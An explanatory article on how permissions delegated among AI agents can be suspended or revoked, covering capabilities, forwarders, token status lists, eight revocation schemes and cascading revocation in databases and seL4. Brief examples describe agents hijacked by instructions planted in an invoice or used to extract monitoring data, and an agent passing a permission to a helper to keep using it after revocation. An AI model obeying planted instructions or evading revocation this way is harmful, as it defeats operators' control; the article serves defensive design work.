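# Suspending and revoking the permissions of AI agents: the trade-offs of cascading revocation

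## Capabilities, delegation and least privilege

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out by calling software tools. Each step, such as reading a file, querying a customer database or paying a bill, needs a permission from a person or system that already held it. An agent that plans a job will often hand parts of it to other agents, along with the permissions those parts require. When something goes wrong, an operator can suspend or revoke an agent's permissions, and either action may spread to every agent further down the chain. Designers of these systems disagree about which action to take and how far it should spread. Their disagreement involves much older ideas in computer security about what a permission is and how it is passed on.

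### Access lists and capabilities

An access list is stored with the resource it protects. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines it as a list of the principals (users or programs) that may access an object. When a request arrives, the system identifies the requester, then looks for that name on the list. With a capability, the user of the resource holds what Saltzer and Schroeder call an "unforgeable ticket". Presenting it proves the right to use the object named on it, so the system doesn't need to identify the presenter.

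Access lists and capabilities can record the same permissions. In a table with a row for each user, a column for each file, and the permitted operations in each cell, an access list is one column and a user's capabilities are one row. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that the two differ once the table starts to change. An access list has to name its users, so its maintainer needs an up-to-date record of them. That is manageable for employees but not for programs that start and stop all day, and in practice such systems run all of a person's programs under that person's account. Permission to change one entry also tends to come with permission to change the whole list, which leaves ordinary users unable to give anyone else access. With capabilities, each running program can hold and manage its own permissions.

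Access lists and capabilities also differ in how a request identifies its target. With an access list, the request carries a name, such as a file path, and the system looks up the permission separately. A capability both identifies the target and grants permission to use it. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) recounts a real case in which separating the two led to a security failure. A company that rented out computer time let its compiler write to a billing file so that it could charge customers for each run. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output. The system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the bills. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program like this, which holds permissions from two parties and cannot distinguish which one it is using for whom. If the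 customer had needed to supply a capability for the output file, the trick would have failed, because the customer had no capability for the billing file.

### How a program comes to hold a reference

The object-capability model is the strictest version of this idea. Software in this model consists of objects that can affect one another only by sending messages along references, and no object can forge a reference. A capability is simply such a reference. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, a doctoral dissertation, sets out every way in which one object, B, can come to hold a reference to another object, C:

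- **Initial conditions.** B already holds the reference when the analysis begins.
- **Parenthood.** B creates C, and at that moment B has the only reference to it.
- **Endowment.** A third object, A, already holds a reference to C. It creates B and builds the reference into B from the start.
- **Introduction.** A, B and C all exist, and A holds references to both of the others. A sends B a message that contains its reference to C.

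Miller sums up the rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity". All access derives from earlier access, so two groups of objects with no reference between them can never acquire one, because no object can introduce them.

Under these rules, delegation is part of the normal running of a program. When a word processor asks a printing service to print a document, it sends a message containing a reference to the document. That message both makes the request and grants the access needed to fulfil it, so no administrator has to edit a list. Parenthood gives access only to newly made things, so once a system is running, every new holder of an existing resource gets its access from a previous holder. A rule against passing references on would stop most programs from cooperating. The model still limits who can delegate to whom, because A needs a reference to B before it can send B anything. Two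 programs can therefore be kept apart only by never connecting them, directly or through others.

### Least privilege and attenuation

The principle of least privilege holds that each program should have only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* illustrates this with two Unix commands that copy one file into another. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the copying program receives two file names and has to open the files itself. Since the user might have typed any name, the program must run with access to every file the user can reach. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command interpreter opens both files and passes them to the program already open. Unix still lets `cat` run with the user's full access, but `cat` needs only the two open files. If it were limited to those, it could still make the copy, and the only file it could damage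 would be `bar.txt`.

To pass on only part of a permission, a holder must first narrow it, which is called attenuation. For example, a planning agent that can read, edit and delete a company's invoices might assign a second agent to list the amounts due. If the planner passes on its own capability, a mistake by the second agent could delete the records. Instead, the planner can create an intermediate object that holds the full capability but accepts only read requests, and give the second agent a reference to that object. The second agent can then read any invoice but can't edit or delete one. Habitat Chronicles describes the same construction for files and notes that one can stack such objects, with one narrowing a file system to a single file and another narrowing that file to read-only access. Along any one chain of grants, permissions can therefore stay the same or shrink, but never grow.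 However, an agent that receives grants from two sources may end up with more than either giver had.

It is hard to know the least privilege an agent needs. Ordinary software spells out its steps in advance, but a language-model agent works them out as it goes, so the permissions it needs change during the task. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, consider an agent that pays a person's bills the day before they fall due. It needs permission to move money, which it could also use to put the money into a risky venture. Having the agent ask the user before each new permission avoids this, but only until the user tires of the questions and clicks "OK" without reading them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), describes the same tension, in which the first grant must leave the agent room to discover what the task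 involves but still limit what it does next. Attenuated delegation partly solves this by having one agent hold the wider grant and give others narrow parts of it as the work becomes clear, though the agent with the wide grant remains as dangerous as before.

### Why a ban on delegation tends to backfire

Many systems let the issuer of a permission forbid the holder to pass it on, or limit how many times it can be passed on. Alan Karp, a computer scientist who has advocated capabilities for decades, argues in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* that such restrictions make a system less secure. He imagines someone who can both query and update a database but has reached the limit on delegation. This person wants to run a query with a program they only half trust. It would be safer to give the program permission only to query, but the system refuses because that would be another delegation.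 The person is then tempted to give the program their own credential, which also lets it update the database in the person's name and at their risk. In Karp's example, the limit rules out the safe form of sharing and erases the record of who did what, but it doesn't prevent sharing.

Blocking credential sharing as well does not prevent delegation, because the holder can still relay a program's requests as if they were its own. Karp adds that setting a cap on handovers assumes knowledge of how other people run their businesses. A limit of three may suit every supplier today but fail once one of them adds a countersigning step. Karp would replace the ban with a request, "Please do not delegate", and let holders record their reasons for not following it.

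This argument rests more on professional experience than on measurement. Karp cites years of consulting, and Habitat Chronicles gives the example of the executive assistant who knows the boss's password, which its author has found to be almost universal. *Delegated Authority Evaluations* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026), a Decentralized Identity Foundation review of permission standards, takes the same position and does not mark a standard down for lacking a no-delegation rule. But Karp contributed to that review and edited the report by Bucci and colleagues, so the three documents hardly count as independent support.

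Bucci and colleagues think the argument about people applies with more force to agents, since the threat of punishment barely keeps people from sharing credentials and is unlikely to work on an agent at all. The argument is weaker if secret keys are kept outside the agent, in a simpler and more predictable component that uses them on the agent's behalf, as Zagidulin and Caballero recommend, because an agent cannot give away a key it never has. But the agent can still relay requests, and a ban on delegation would still block the narrow grant that Karp's database user needed.

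### How present agents hold permissions

The simplest way to give an agent access to a service is an API key, a long secret string that the service issues to an account. Any program that presents the key gets all of the key's access, which is often far more than one task requires.

OAuth, a widely used standard for granting one program limited access to a service, replaces the permanent secret with tokens. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common way of connecting agents to tools, builds on OAuth. Under this protocol, an authorization server checks with the user if necessary and issues an access token. The agent's client software presents the token on behalf of the resource owner, and the server that offers the tool accepts or refuses it. Access tokens usually expire soon, so the client may also hold a refresh token to obtain new ones without asking the user again. The Agentic AI Foundation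 considers refresh tokens particularly important for agents, which can keep working long after the user's initial involvement. To pass on part of its access, an agent has to exchange its token for another at the authorization server.

Zagidulin and Caballero note that a chain of signed delegation tokens can grow while every server is unreachable. To extend the chain, a token's holder writes a narrower grant, signs it with its own key and passes it on with the record of earlier grants. The component that guards the resource then checks the signatures back to the original issuer.

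All of these are data, which makes them easier to copy than the references of the object-capability model. Zagidulin and Caballero warn that tokens turn up in logs and in the text that an agent's language model is processing. If possession is enough to use a token, a stolen copy works as well as the original. They also describe users who paste their own OAuth token into an agent's instructions. The agent then acts as the user, and its actions can't be distinguished from the user's in the log. They call this impersonation and say it happens when a system offers no proper way to delegate.

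Agents delegate more often than people do, partly because they are short-lived. An employee may keep one account for years, but an agent may exist for only a few seconds to do one piece of work, and its successor needs its own grant. Agents also create more grants by dividing up work. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has to prepare a report from company records and send it out. It retrieves the records, writes a draft, gives the draft to another agent for review, and may use an outside service for some of the processing. The user asked only for a report, and the assistant chose these handovers while it worked. Delegation is also fast, because software can issue a signed grant in the time it takes to compute one signature, without human involvement. Bucci and colleagues conclude that adding agents to access lists as they come and go is impractical.

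### An example with five agents

The example used from here on is a company with five agents that handle its invoices. All their permissions originate from the finance department's own system, called the root. The root gives planner P wide access to invoices and payments, and gives auditor Q the right to read the records. P gives invoice reader R permission to read invoices and payment agent Y permission to pay bills. Q also needs invoices read, so it separately grants R permission to read them. R lets archive agent Z read the paid invoices to keep copies.

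| From | To | What the grant permits |
|---|---|---|
| Root | P | Read, edit and delete invoices; make payments up to a set sum |
| Root | Q | Read invoices and payment records |
| P | R | Read invoices |
| P | Y | Make payments up to a set sum |
| Q | R | Read invoices |
| R | Z | Read paid invoices |

The table can be drawn as a graph with the root at the top and P and Q side by side beneath it. The next line has Y under P, and R between P and Q. Z is at the bottom, under R. Each row of the table is an arrow from the giver to the receiver. Two arrows leave the root, two leave P, one leaves Q and one leaves R. Two of the six end at R.

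The drawing is a delegation graph. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) defines such a graph as a set of points *V*, one for each agent, and a set of arrows *E*, where an arrow (*p*, *c*) means that *p* has delegated a permission to *c*. Each arrow is signed so that others can check who made the grant. The arrows never form a loop, because a repeated step counts as a new event with its own point. Some points are roots, which everyone who checks permissions has agreed in advance to trust. The set reach(*G*) contains every point in a graph *G* that can be reached from a root by following arrows. In the example, reach(*G*) is the root and all five agents.

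In this example, R may read invoices if it has permission from either P or Q. Liu and colleagues call this rule disjunctive authority, under which an agent is authorized as long as at least one unbroken path of valid grants leads to it from a root. The six arrows alone don't show which rule applies, because a company could instead require both P and Q to agree before R reads anything.

Ordinary framework code can produce agents with two parents, like R. Liu and colleagues ran workflows built with LangGraph, a popular framework for multi-agent programs, and found at least one such agent in 13 of 25 combinations of workflow and input. The researchers chose those combinations, so the figure does not estimate how common such agents are at companies that use AI agents.

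Y depends on a single path, from the root through P. R has two paths, one through P and one through Q. Z also has a path through each, although neither P nor Q has granted Z anything, and they may have no record that it exists.

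## What suspending a permission does and what revoking it does

Suspending a permission makes it unusable but keeps the grant, so an operator can switch it on again. Revoking it ends the grant, so the agent needs a new one before it can resume work. A plain capability can't be suspended or revoked, because whoever holds the reference can use it without asking for approval. To make both possible, capability systems put a go-between in front of the resource, and token systems keep a record for the gateway to check.

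### Why a giver cannot take back a plain capability

Once P has sent R a reference to the invoice store, P cannot delete that reference from R's memory. Redell's doctoral thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (1974), treats this as a problem of changing trust. Copying a capability works well as long as the giver's trust in the receiver doesn't fall. If it does, the giver can send a weaker capability as a replacement, but must assume that the receiver will keep the old one too.

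Redell considers several remedies that leave the capabilities themselves unchanged. The giver could keep control of the receiver and search its memory for copies of the capability. But a running program can move its copies during the search, so the system has to halt it first. Any copies that have already reached other programs remain. A system could mark some capabilities as impossible to copy, but then the holder cannot delegate them. The owner could also change the resource's internal identifier, which disables every outstanding capability for that resource at once. In the invoice example, a company that did this to stop R would also cut off P, Q and Z.

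### A forwarder with a switch

Capability designers still remedy this by never handing out the direct reference. The giver instead provides a reference to an intermediate object, as in attenuation, but keeps a way to disable that object. Redell calls the object a "caretaker" and describes it as a standard escape hatch in protection systems.

Miller and Shapiro write the caretaker in about a dozen lines of code. The code produces two objects that share one variable, which points to the resource. The giver hands out the first object, which forwards requests, and keeps the second, which can empty the variable. An on/off value added to the same code makes suspension possible. In *Delegation technologies* (Karp, 2026), a mailing-list discussion about delegation for AI agents, the participant Matt Rice describes such an "enabled" field in Miller's dissertation. With both controls, the code looks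 like this:

```
make_forwarder(resource):
    target  = resource
    enabled = true

    forwarder.request(r):
        if target is empty:   refuse
        if enabled is false:  refuse
        otherwise:            send r to target, return the answer

    control.suspend():  enabled = false
    control.resume():   enabled = true
    control.revoke():   target  = empty

    return forwarder, control
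```

Suppose P puts a forwarder in front of its invoice permission, gives R the forwarder and keeps the control that disables it. R builds Z's narrower access to paid invoices on top of the same forwarder. When P calls `suspend`, R's next request through the forwarder fails, and so does Z's, even if P does not know that Z exists. Miller and colleagues explain that this works at any depth because a receiver who only ever had the forwarder cannot pass on anything else, so disabling it stops everyone who got access through it. R can still read invoices through its separate grant from Q, but Z cannot unless R gives it a second reference built on that grant.

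If P then calls `resume`, both agents can work again with the references they already have. After `revoke`, they still hold those references, but the forwarder no longer points to anything. P never lost its own access, so it can build a new forwarder, but it has to send the new reference to R, and R has to rebuild Z's.

Revocation is permanent in this code only because no line sets `target` back to the resource. Redell describes a simpler variant in which the giver keeps the real capability in a slot of memory, hands out a pointer to the slot, and revokes access by erasing the slot. Writing the same capability back would make every old pointer work again. Writing a different one would give the holders of those pointers access to something nobody meant them to have, so Redell concludes that a slot must never be reused for another purpose.

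The caretaker also explains a long dispute over whether capability systems can revoke access at all. Miller and colleagues quote researchers who thought it infeasible, and they concede part of the point, since the receiver keeps its capability. But the capability no longer provides access. Miller and Shapiro point out that forwarders are awkward for anyone investigating an incident. A security officer who lists the holders of direct references to the invoice store will find P but not R or Z, because P followed good practice and shared only the forwarder.

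The forwarder also protects nothing if the resource gives out direct references to itself. If the invoice store replied to one of R's requests with such a reference, R could bypass the forwarder from then on. Miller and Shapiro state that their simple version assumes the resource will not do this. Each request also takes an extra step, which Redell feared could take far longer than the memory access it guarded. Miller and colleagues report that two later operating systems, KeyKOS and EROS, reduced this delay by storing the result of following the chain. The delay should matter less for an agent that calls tools over a network, because each call is already slow.

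Finally, the giver must decide in advance whether a reference can be revoked. A reference handed out without a forwarder can't be revoked later, and Redell accepts this as a valid complaint about his own design too. He advises making a capability revocable whenever there is any doubt about the receiver. Karp prefers signed certificates and tokens partly because they don't force this choice. With them, the operator can tell the resource to stop honouring a particular delegation, even if nobody planned for that when making it.

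### How tokens record the difference

An issuer cannot empty a token that an agent has already copied, but it can publish the token's status for gateways to look up. Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026), in *Token Status List (TSL)*, specify a common format for this. Each token contains the address of a list and a position in it. The list is a compressed and signed row of numbers, one for each token:

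| Value | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | VALID | The token is good |
| 1 | INVALID | The issuer has revoked or cancelled the token |
| 2 | SUSPENDED | The token is temporarily invalid |

A list that records only whether tokens are valid or invalid needs one bit per token. An issuer that also wants to suspend tokens needs at least two, because suspension is recorded as the value 2. With two bits per token, a list of a million tokens grows from 125,000 to 250,000 bytes before compression. The encoding lets an issuer change a 1 (invalid) back to valid as easily as a 2 (suspended), so whether revocation is permanent depends on the issuer's practice, much as it depends on the programmer's choice in the forwarder.

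The gateway checks the token's signature and expiry before it looks at the list, so it rejects an expired token even if the token's status is VALID. If an operator suspends a one-hour token and the investigation takes two hours, the token will have expired by the time the operator lifts the suspension, and the agent will need a new one. With short-lived access tokens, suspension is useful mainly when the operator applies it to something longer-lived, such as the refresh token or the underlying grant.

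The specification by Looker and colleagues is still a draft and has not been published as an RFC, the form in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes its standards. In late November 2026 it was undergoing its first edit in the RFC Editor's queue and was due to become a Proposed Standard.

The draft's privacy advice weighs against suspension. Because one list covers many tokens, a gateway can download it without revealing to the issuer which token it is checking. But a gateway that has seen a token once can note its position in the list and keep checking that entry. Looker and colleagues give the example of someone tracking the suspension of an employee's credential. Outsiders can also download a public list and estimate how many tokens an organisation has issued and how often it revokes them. The draft suggests random positions and decoy entries to make this harder.

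Every status beyond VALID and INVALID gives observers more information, and the draft advises its users to consider whether revocation and re-issuance would suit them better. A supplier who saw that a customer's payment agent had been suspended for two days might well guess that something had gone wrong. This concern is weaker inside a single company, where the same operator runs the agents and the gateways.

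A change to a status list also takes effect more slowly than a change at a forwarder. To save traffic, gateways keep a copy of the list for a period that the issuer recommends, which is 12 hours (43,200 seconds) in the draft's sample list. A gateway that fetched the list a minute before an operator suspended a token could follow the recommendation and still accept that token for almost 12 hours. For critical uses, the draft describes a stricter schedule that counts from the time the issuer signed the list, but the gateway makes the final choice.

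Microsoft's Entra ID, a sign-in service for companies, has a similar gap, although it doesn't use a status list. When an administrator disables an account, the service stops issuing tokens to it. Access tokens already issued generally work until they expire, often an hour or more later, except in applications built to receive Microsoft's notices of such changes.

### Certificate hold

Websites prove their identity with X.509 certificates, a format that has long supported both suspension and revocation. An issuer withdraws a certificate by putting its serial number on a revocation list, usually with a reason. If the reason is "certificate hold", the issuer can later release the certificate and remove the entry. Software that checks only whether a certificate is on the list will reject it in either case, so a hold needs no special support from the checker.

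The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate issuers and browser makers, sets the rules for publicly trusted website certificates. Under those rules, an issuer can revoke a certificate but cannot suspend it by placing it on hold. Private certificate systems, such as a company's own, can still use holds.

Looker and colleagues designed their list partly in response to problems with revoking website certificates. Traditional revocation lists scale poorly, and checking certificates one at a time reveals to a third party which site a user is visiting.

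### Eight ways to withdraw a permission

A forwarder or a status list can stop one permission, but an operator must also decide what happens to related grants. Hagström and colleagues classified the options in 2001, based on how database systems handled revocation. *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, by Cramer and Casini, describes the three dimensions of this classification and then criticises it.

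Propagation concerns the grants that the target, the agent losing its permission, has made to others. A local revocation affects only the target, while a global one also affects the agents that depend on those grants. After a local revocation, the system keeps the dependent agents working by giving them replacement grants directly from the revoker.

Dominance concerns grants that the target has received from others. A weak revocation leaves these grants in place, while a strong one overrides them if the grantors' own permissions depend on the revoker. In the invoice example, P cannot override Q's grant to R because Q's permission comes from the root, not from P. The root can override both P's grant and Q's.

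Resilience is whether a revocation still holds after someone grants the permission again. If the revoker deletes the grant, someone may make it again. The revoker can instead issue a negative authorization, a record that the target is not to have the permission. It overrules grants without deleting them and stays in force until someone withdraws it.

With two choices on each dimension, there are eight schemes. Their intended effects are as follows:

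| Scheme | Grants the target has from others | Grants the target has made | New grants to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak local delete | Stay | Stay | Work |
| Weak global delete | Stay | End unless otherwise supported | Work |
| Weak local negative | Stay | Stay | Work, except from the revoker |
| Weak global negative | Stay | Become inactive unless otherwise supported | Work, except from the revoker |
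| Strong local delete | End if they depend on the revoker | Stay | Work |
| Strong global delete | End if they depend on the revoker | End unless otherwise supported | Work |
| Strong local negative | Become inactive if they depend on the revoker | Stay | Blocked if they depend on the revoker |
| Strong global negative | Become inactive if they depend on the revoker | Become inactive unless otherwise supported | Blocked if they depend on the revoker |

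Cascading revocation is global revocation in these terms. Database designers wrote recursive algorithms for it in the 1970s. In the mailing-list discussion, Rob Meijer describes an option between local and global revocation, in which the revoker takes over the target's grants and decides about each one. Karp replies that the revoker rarely knows whom the target delegated to, though he concedes the option may suit some cases.

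### Deletion and negative authorization

An agent whose grant is deleted rather than overruled may get it back from another agent. Suppose the root deletes R's grants because R has behaved oddly. P still needs invoices read and still has the right to delegate, so it may notice that R has lost access and grant the permission again. A strong negative authorization from the root would block that new grant.

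*Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues) gives a small example. Owner A grants a permission to B. B grants it to C and D, C also grants it to D, and D grants it to E. B then issues a strong, global negative authorization against D. This makes B's grant to D inactive, and C's too, because C has the permission only through B. D now has no active grant, so its grant to E also becomes inactive. But all five grants remain on record, and if B withdraws the negative authorization, D and E regain their access. A negative authorization that its issuer can lift is therefore a kind of suspension, even though this literature classes it as revocation.

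A simpler way to make a withdrawal temporary is to delete only the one grant and keep the chain of grants beyond it. Cramer and Casini think this is better than the weak negative authorizations that Hagström and colleagues recommended for the purpose. If the root deletes its grant to P this way, P's grant to Y stays on record but no longer connects to a root, so Y cannot pay any bills. When the root grants P its permission again, the connection is restored and Y can resume without a new grant from P. For Y, this revocation has the same effect as a suspension.

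Negative authorizations become hard to manage once several of them interact. When an agent has both a grant and a negative authorization, the system needs a rule for which one takes precedence. In some systems the negative authorization always does, and in others the newer record does. If the newer record takes precedence, any later grant cancels the negative authorization, which defeats its purpose. Under the rule that Cramer and colleagues study, precedence goes to whoever comes earlier in the chain of delegation.

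They found a security flaw in Hagström and colleagues' application of this idea. A negative authorization was supposed to leave in place any grant made by someone whose own permission did not depend on the revoker. The test for independence looked for a chain of grants that avoided the revoker, but it did not check whether those grants were still active. An agent could therefore keep its access even though every chain leading to it passed through someone who had issued a negative authorization against it.

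A safe definition exists, but deciding whether an agent has access under it can be slow. Cramer and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. A gateway would have to solve it for each call, or at least after each change to the graph. Limiting the length of delegation chains makes the problem manageable. So does requiring the agents to form a tree, in which each has a single parent, but that would rule out agents like R, which has two. The result concerns the worst case, and a computer could easily handle a graph of five agents. It also applies only to this type of negative authorization. Checking for an unbroken path of valid grants, as *VERA* does, is fast.

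### Where the eight schemes go wrong

Most of Cramer and Casini's objections concern cases where a scheme does something its description doesn't suggest. One objection involves timing, and the invoice example illustrates it well. The root has given both P and Q permission to read invoices. P is about to give Q the same permission, perhaps because P has no information that Q already has it. At that moment, the root issues a strong global delete against P.

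If the root's deletion comes first, P loses its permission and Q keeps its own. If P's grant comes first, the deletion spreads from P to Q and removes all of Q's access, including what the root gave it directly. The root has the same reason to trust Q in both cases, and only the order of two nearly simultaneous events differs. Cramer and Casini add that a weak global delete would have let Q keep its access. Strong and weak revocations are supposed to differ only in how they treat other grants to the target, and P, the target here, had no other grants. Because agents delegate so quickly, such races could be more common among them than among the employees these schemes were meant for.

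Another objection concerns revokers that turn out to be untrustworthy. Suppose a company gives a monitoring agent the right to perform strong revocations, and the monitor deletes P's permission. The company later discovers that an attacker controlled the monitor and takes away its right to revoke. P's permission does not come back, because the deletion left no record of it, so someone must grant it again. In the framework Cramer and Casini propose, strong revocations always work through negative authorizations, which depend on the issuer's right to make them. Removing the monitor's right would cancel its negative authorization and restore P's access.

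They also argue that a weak negative authorization contradicts itself. A negative authorization is supposed to block later grants, but a weak one doesn't override grants made by others, so any other grantor can undo its effect.

To prevent such surprises, Cramer and Casini borrow a method from social choice theory, the study of voting rules. They first write down conditions that any sound scheme should meet, then check existing schemes against them. They propose four:

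- A local revocation changes only the target's access.
- If nothing happens after a revocation, it makes no difference whether it was the kind that blocks later grants.
- No revocation gives anyone more access, unless it takes away someone's right to perform strong revocations.
- The order of two actions does not matter when neither should affect the other.

Hagström and colleagues defined two versions of their framework, one in which grants prevail over conflicting negative authorizations and one in which the negative authorizations prevail. According to Cramer and Casini, the first version meets three of the four conditions and the second meets two, with both failing the condition on timing. An earlier framework by Cramer and others fails on timing only for local revocations, and Cramer and Casini's new framework meets all four conditions.

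These proofs are about definitions, and the four conditions rest on Cramer and Casini's intuitions about what a revocation should do. They acknowledge that the conditions do not capture everything one might want. They do not show that operators make fewer mistakes with the new framework, or that it suits agents. But the timing and monitor examples are persuasive even without the formal proofs, because each ends in an outcome that the person withdrawing the permission would not have chosen.

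### The reason for withdrawing a permission

None of the eight schemes is right for every case. Cramer and Casini illustrate this with two employees who have each passed permissions on to colleagues. One is moving to another position, so the company withdraws the permissions the new job doesn't need. The colleagues' work goes on, so it makes sense to let them keep theirs. The other employee has abused the permissions. The company can no longer trust that employee's decisions, including decisions about who should have access, so it makes sense to remove the colleagues' permissions too.

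Both cases have close parallels among agents. When a company replaces P with a newer version, it has no reason to distrust P's earlier grants to R and Y, and a local revocation would let R and Y finish their work. If an attacker has taken control of P through an instruction hidden in an invoice, the attacker may have made those grants, so the company needs a global revocation.

In an earlier paper, Cramer and others tried to build such reasons into the system, using a special logic for statements about trust. Cramer and Casini now describe that logic as highly complex and doubt that one can tell whether it captures people's intuitions correctly. In their newer framework, the person withdrawing the permission picks the scheme and does not have to give a reason.

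That person has to know the reason, which is easier with an employee who changes jobs than with an agent that has just made a strange payment. The agent may have misread an invoice, followed a planted instruction, or acted correctly on information that the operator has not seen. These cases call for different schemes, and the operator may have to act before finding out which one occurred.

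## The case for revoking everything that was delegated

An operator who must act before knowing what went wrong can assume the worst and revoke every permission that came through the suspect agent, no matter how many times it has been passed on since. Supporters of full cascading revocation argue that this follows from the nature of delegation, and that it is the only safe response when the agent may have been working for an attacker.

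### Why a permission should end with its source

A delegate has no authority of its own. P can let Y pay bills only because the root lets P pay them. If the root withdraws P's permission and Y can still pay, Y is spending the company's money under a permission that no one entitled to give it still supports. Under AEGIS's *Revocation and Kill-Switch Semantics* (2026), a draft standard for managing the permissions of AI agents, a sub-agent cannot hold delegated authority from a source that has lost it, and a revocation must reach the full depth of the chain. Without such a rule, an agent that expected to lose a permission could pass it to a helper and keep using it through the helper.

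Revoking delegated permissions also helps contain abuse. In AEGIS's worked example, an attacker uses planted instructions to take over a security agent and tries to extract data through the agent's permission to query monitoring records. The agent has already delegated that permission to a second agent, which reads network logs. When the head of security stops the first agent, the second loses the delegated permission too, so no one has to work out beforehand whether the second agent is helping the attacker, has also been taken over, or is uninvolved.

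Cascading revocation also requires little work from the operator. To choose which grants to keep, the operator would have to find and judge grants they have probably never seen, as Karp noted, and a hostile agent could be making new ones in the meantime.

The argument from derivation shows that a permission needs a valid source, but it gives no reason to revoke the permissions R received from Q when P is at fault. AEGIS accordingly leaves independent grants in place. The argument from abuse does not apply to routine replacements.

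### Recursive revocation in databases

Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, worked out the first detailed method for revoking delegated rights. They designed it for System R, an experimental IBM database. System R had no central administrator in the usual sense. Whoever created a table held every right to it and could grant those rights to others, with or without the right to pass them on.

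Their definition of revocation requires the records to look afterwards as if the revoked grant had never existed, so any later grant that would have failed without it must also be deleted. To find those grants without retracing every chain, the system records the time each grant was made. When a user loses a grant, the system looks for the earliest remaining grant that gives the user the same right and permission to pass it on. It then deletes every grant of that right that the user made before the time of that remaining grant, and repeats the procedure for each person who lost a grant as a result.

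The following table adds times to the invoice example. Everyone except Z may pass the permission on.

| Time | From | To | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Root | P | Read invoices |
| 15 | Root | Q | Read invoices |
| 20 | P | R | Read invoices |
| 30 | R | Z | Read paid invoices |
| 40 | Q | R | Read invoices |

Suppose P revokes its grant to R at time 50. The earliest grant R still holds is Q's, from time 40. R gave Z the permission at time 30, when R had it only from P, so the system deletes R's grant to Z. R can still read invoices, but Z cannot. If Q had made its grant at time 25, Z would have kept its access.

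Comparing the times of grants also prevents a simple form of collusion. For example, R might have received nothing from Q, shared its permission with a helper, H, at time 30, and received the same permission back from H at time 35. After the revocation, a system that checked only whether R still had a grant from someone would find H's and leave both agents with access. Under Griffiths and Wade's procedure, R's only remaining grant, from time 35, is too late to support its grant to H at time 30, so the system deletes the grant to H. H then has no source for the permission, so the system deletes its grant to R too.

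### Fagin's correction

The 1976 method had a flaw in how it handled repeated grants. If one user gave another the same permission twice, the system kept the time of the first grant and ignored the second. Griffiths and Wade chose this because, if the system kept only the later time, a revocation could delete legitimate grants that the receiver had made between the two.

Ronald Fagin, also at IBM, showed in 1978 that the rule could remove access that a user should have kept. Adding one row to the table shows the flaw. At time 45, after receiving Q's grant, R grants Z the same permission again. The system treats this as a duplicate and ignores it. When P revokes its grant to R at time 50, the system has a record only of R's grant to Z from time 30 and deletes it, so Z loses access.

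This is wrong by the method's own definition. If P had never granted R anything, R's grant at time 30 would have failed, but the one at time 45 would have succeeded because R had the permission from Q by then. Fagin's remedy was to record every grant separately, so that the system deletes the grant from time 30 and keeps the one from time 45. Software agents may well run into this case more often than database users did, since a planner that issues a new grant for every step will produce many repeated grants.

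### Labelled grants

Even a correct version of this method can surprise the person revoking, because whether Z keeps its access depends on when Q made its grant to R. P did not control that timing and may not be able to see it. Griffiths and Wade saw this as a loss of control for P and proposed labels as a remedy. P attaches a label to its grant, and R passes the permission to Z under the same label. When P revokes the labelled grant, Z loses the permission too, even if R still has it from Q. The exception is when R holds a grant with the same label from an independent source.

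Griffiths and Wade wanted labels to reproduce the behaviour of capability systems such as Redell's, in which each copy has exactly one source. In this strict form of the cascade, the grants form a tree, and revoking one removes everything below it. The strict form is easier to predict than the timestamped form, but it can take access from Z when the timestamped form would not.

The System R cascade removed views as well as permissions. A view was a saved query that other users could read like a table. If a user lost all rights to the underlying table, the system deleted the views that user had built on it and revoked any grants of those views.

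### One revoke call in seL4

seL4, a small operating-system kernel in which programs reach every resource through capabilities, uses the strict form today. The kernel keeps a capability derivation tree, which records the capability each copy came from (Grosvenor and Walker, 2026, *seL4 Reference Manual*). When a program calls `revoke` on a capability, the kernel deletes all the capabilities derived from it, in every program, but leaves the caller's own capability in place.

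Revoking everything that was delegated lets a program that has shared a resource become its only holder again. It also lets the system reuse memory safely. If a partial cascade left a capability to a block of memory in place, an old program could access data that a new program had put there.

The tree has fewer levels than the chain of handovers because, in most cases, an original capability has only one level of derived copies, and a copy of a copy becomes a sibling of the copy it was made from. If the root gave both P and Q copies of one ordinary capability, revoking it would delete Q's copy along with P's. For message channels, the root can avoid this by making a separate marked capability for each branch. It keeps the one for P's branch and gives P a copy. Revoking that marked capability then deletes P's copy and any that P passed to R or Y, but not those in Q's branch. R still can't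 use `revoke` to withdraw only the copy it gave to Z, because R's and Z's copies are siblings. A programmer who asked about this on the seL4 mailing list, in *Support for multiple levels of derived capabilities?*, understood that early versions had allowed several levels, which let a holder in the middle revoke the copies below it.

Revoking every copy with a single call has several drawbacks. The kernel must track where copies came from, and a revocation has to delete every one. *CSpace D*, a part of seL4's formal specification, allows for deletions that take a long time. A revocation can also destroy resources, because when the kernel deletes the last capability to an object, it destroys the object and prepares its memory for reuse. If that object held capabilities, the kernel deletes those too, which may destroy further objects.

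Grosvenor and Walker warn that a cascading revocation can stop partway, leaving some descendants in place, if it destroys the program that called `revoke` or the storage that holds the capability it is working from. They advise programmers to design their systems so that neither can happen. The same advice applies to agents, since an incident-response agent should not depend on a grant that it may have to revoke.

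### CASCADE and RESTRICT

*The Griffith-Wade Scheme*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, describes the 1976 mechanism as essentially unchanged in later databases. SQL, the standard database language, added a choice for the person revoking a grant, though. With `CASCADE`, the database also removes the grants that depend on the revoked one, while with `RESTRICT`, it rejects the whole command if any such grants exist.

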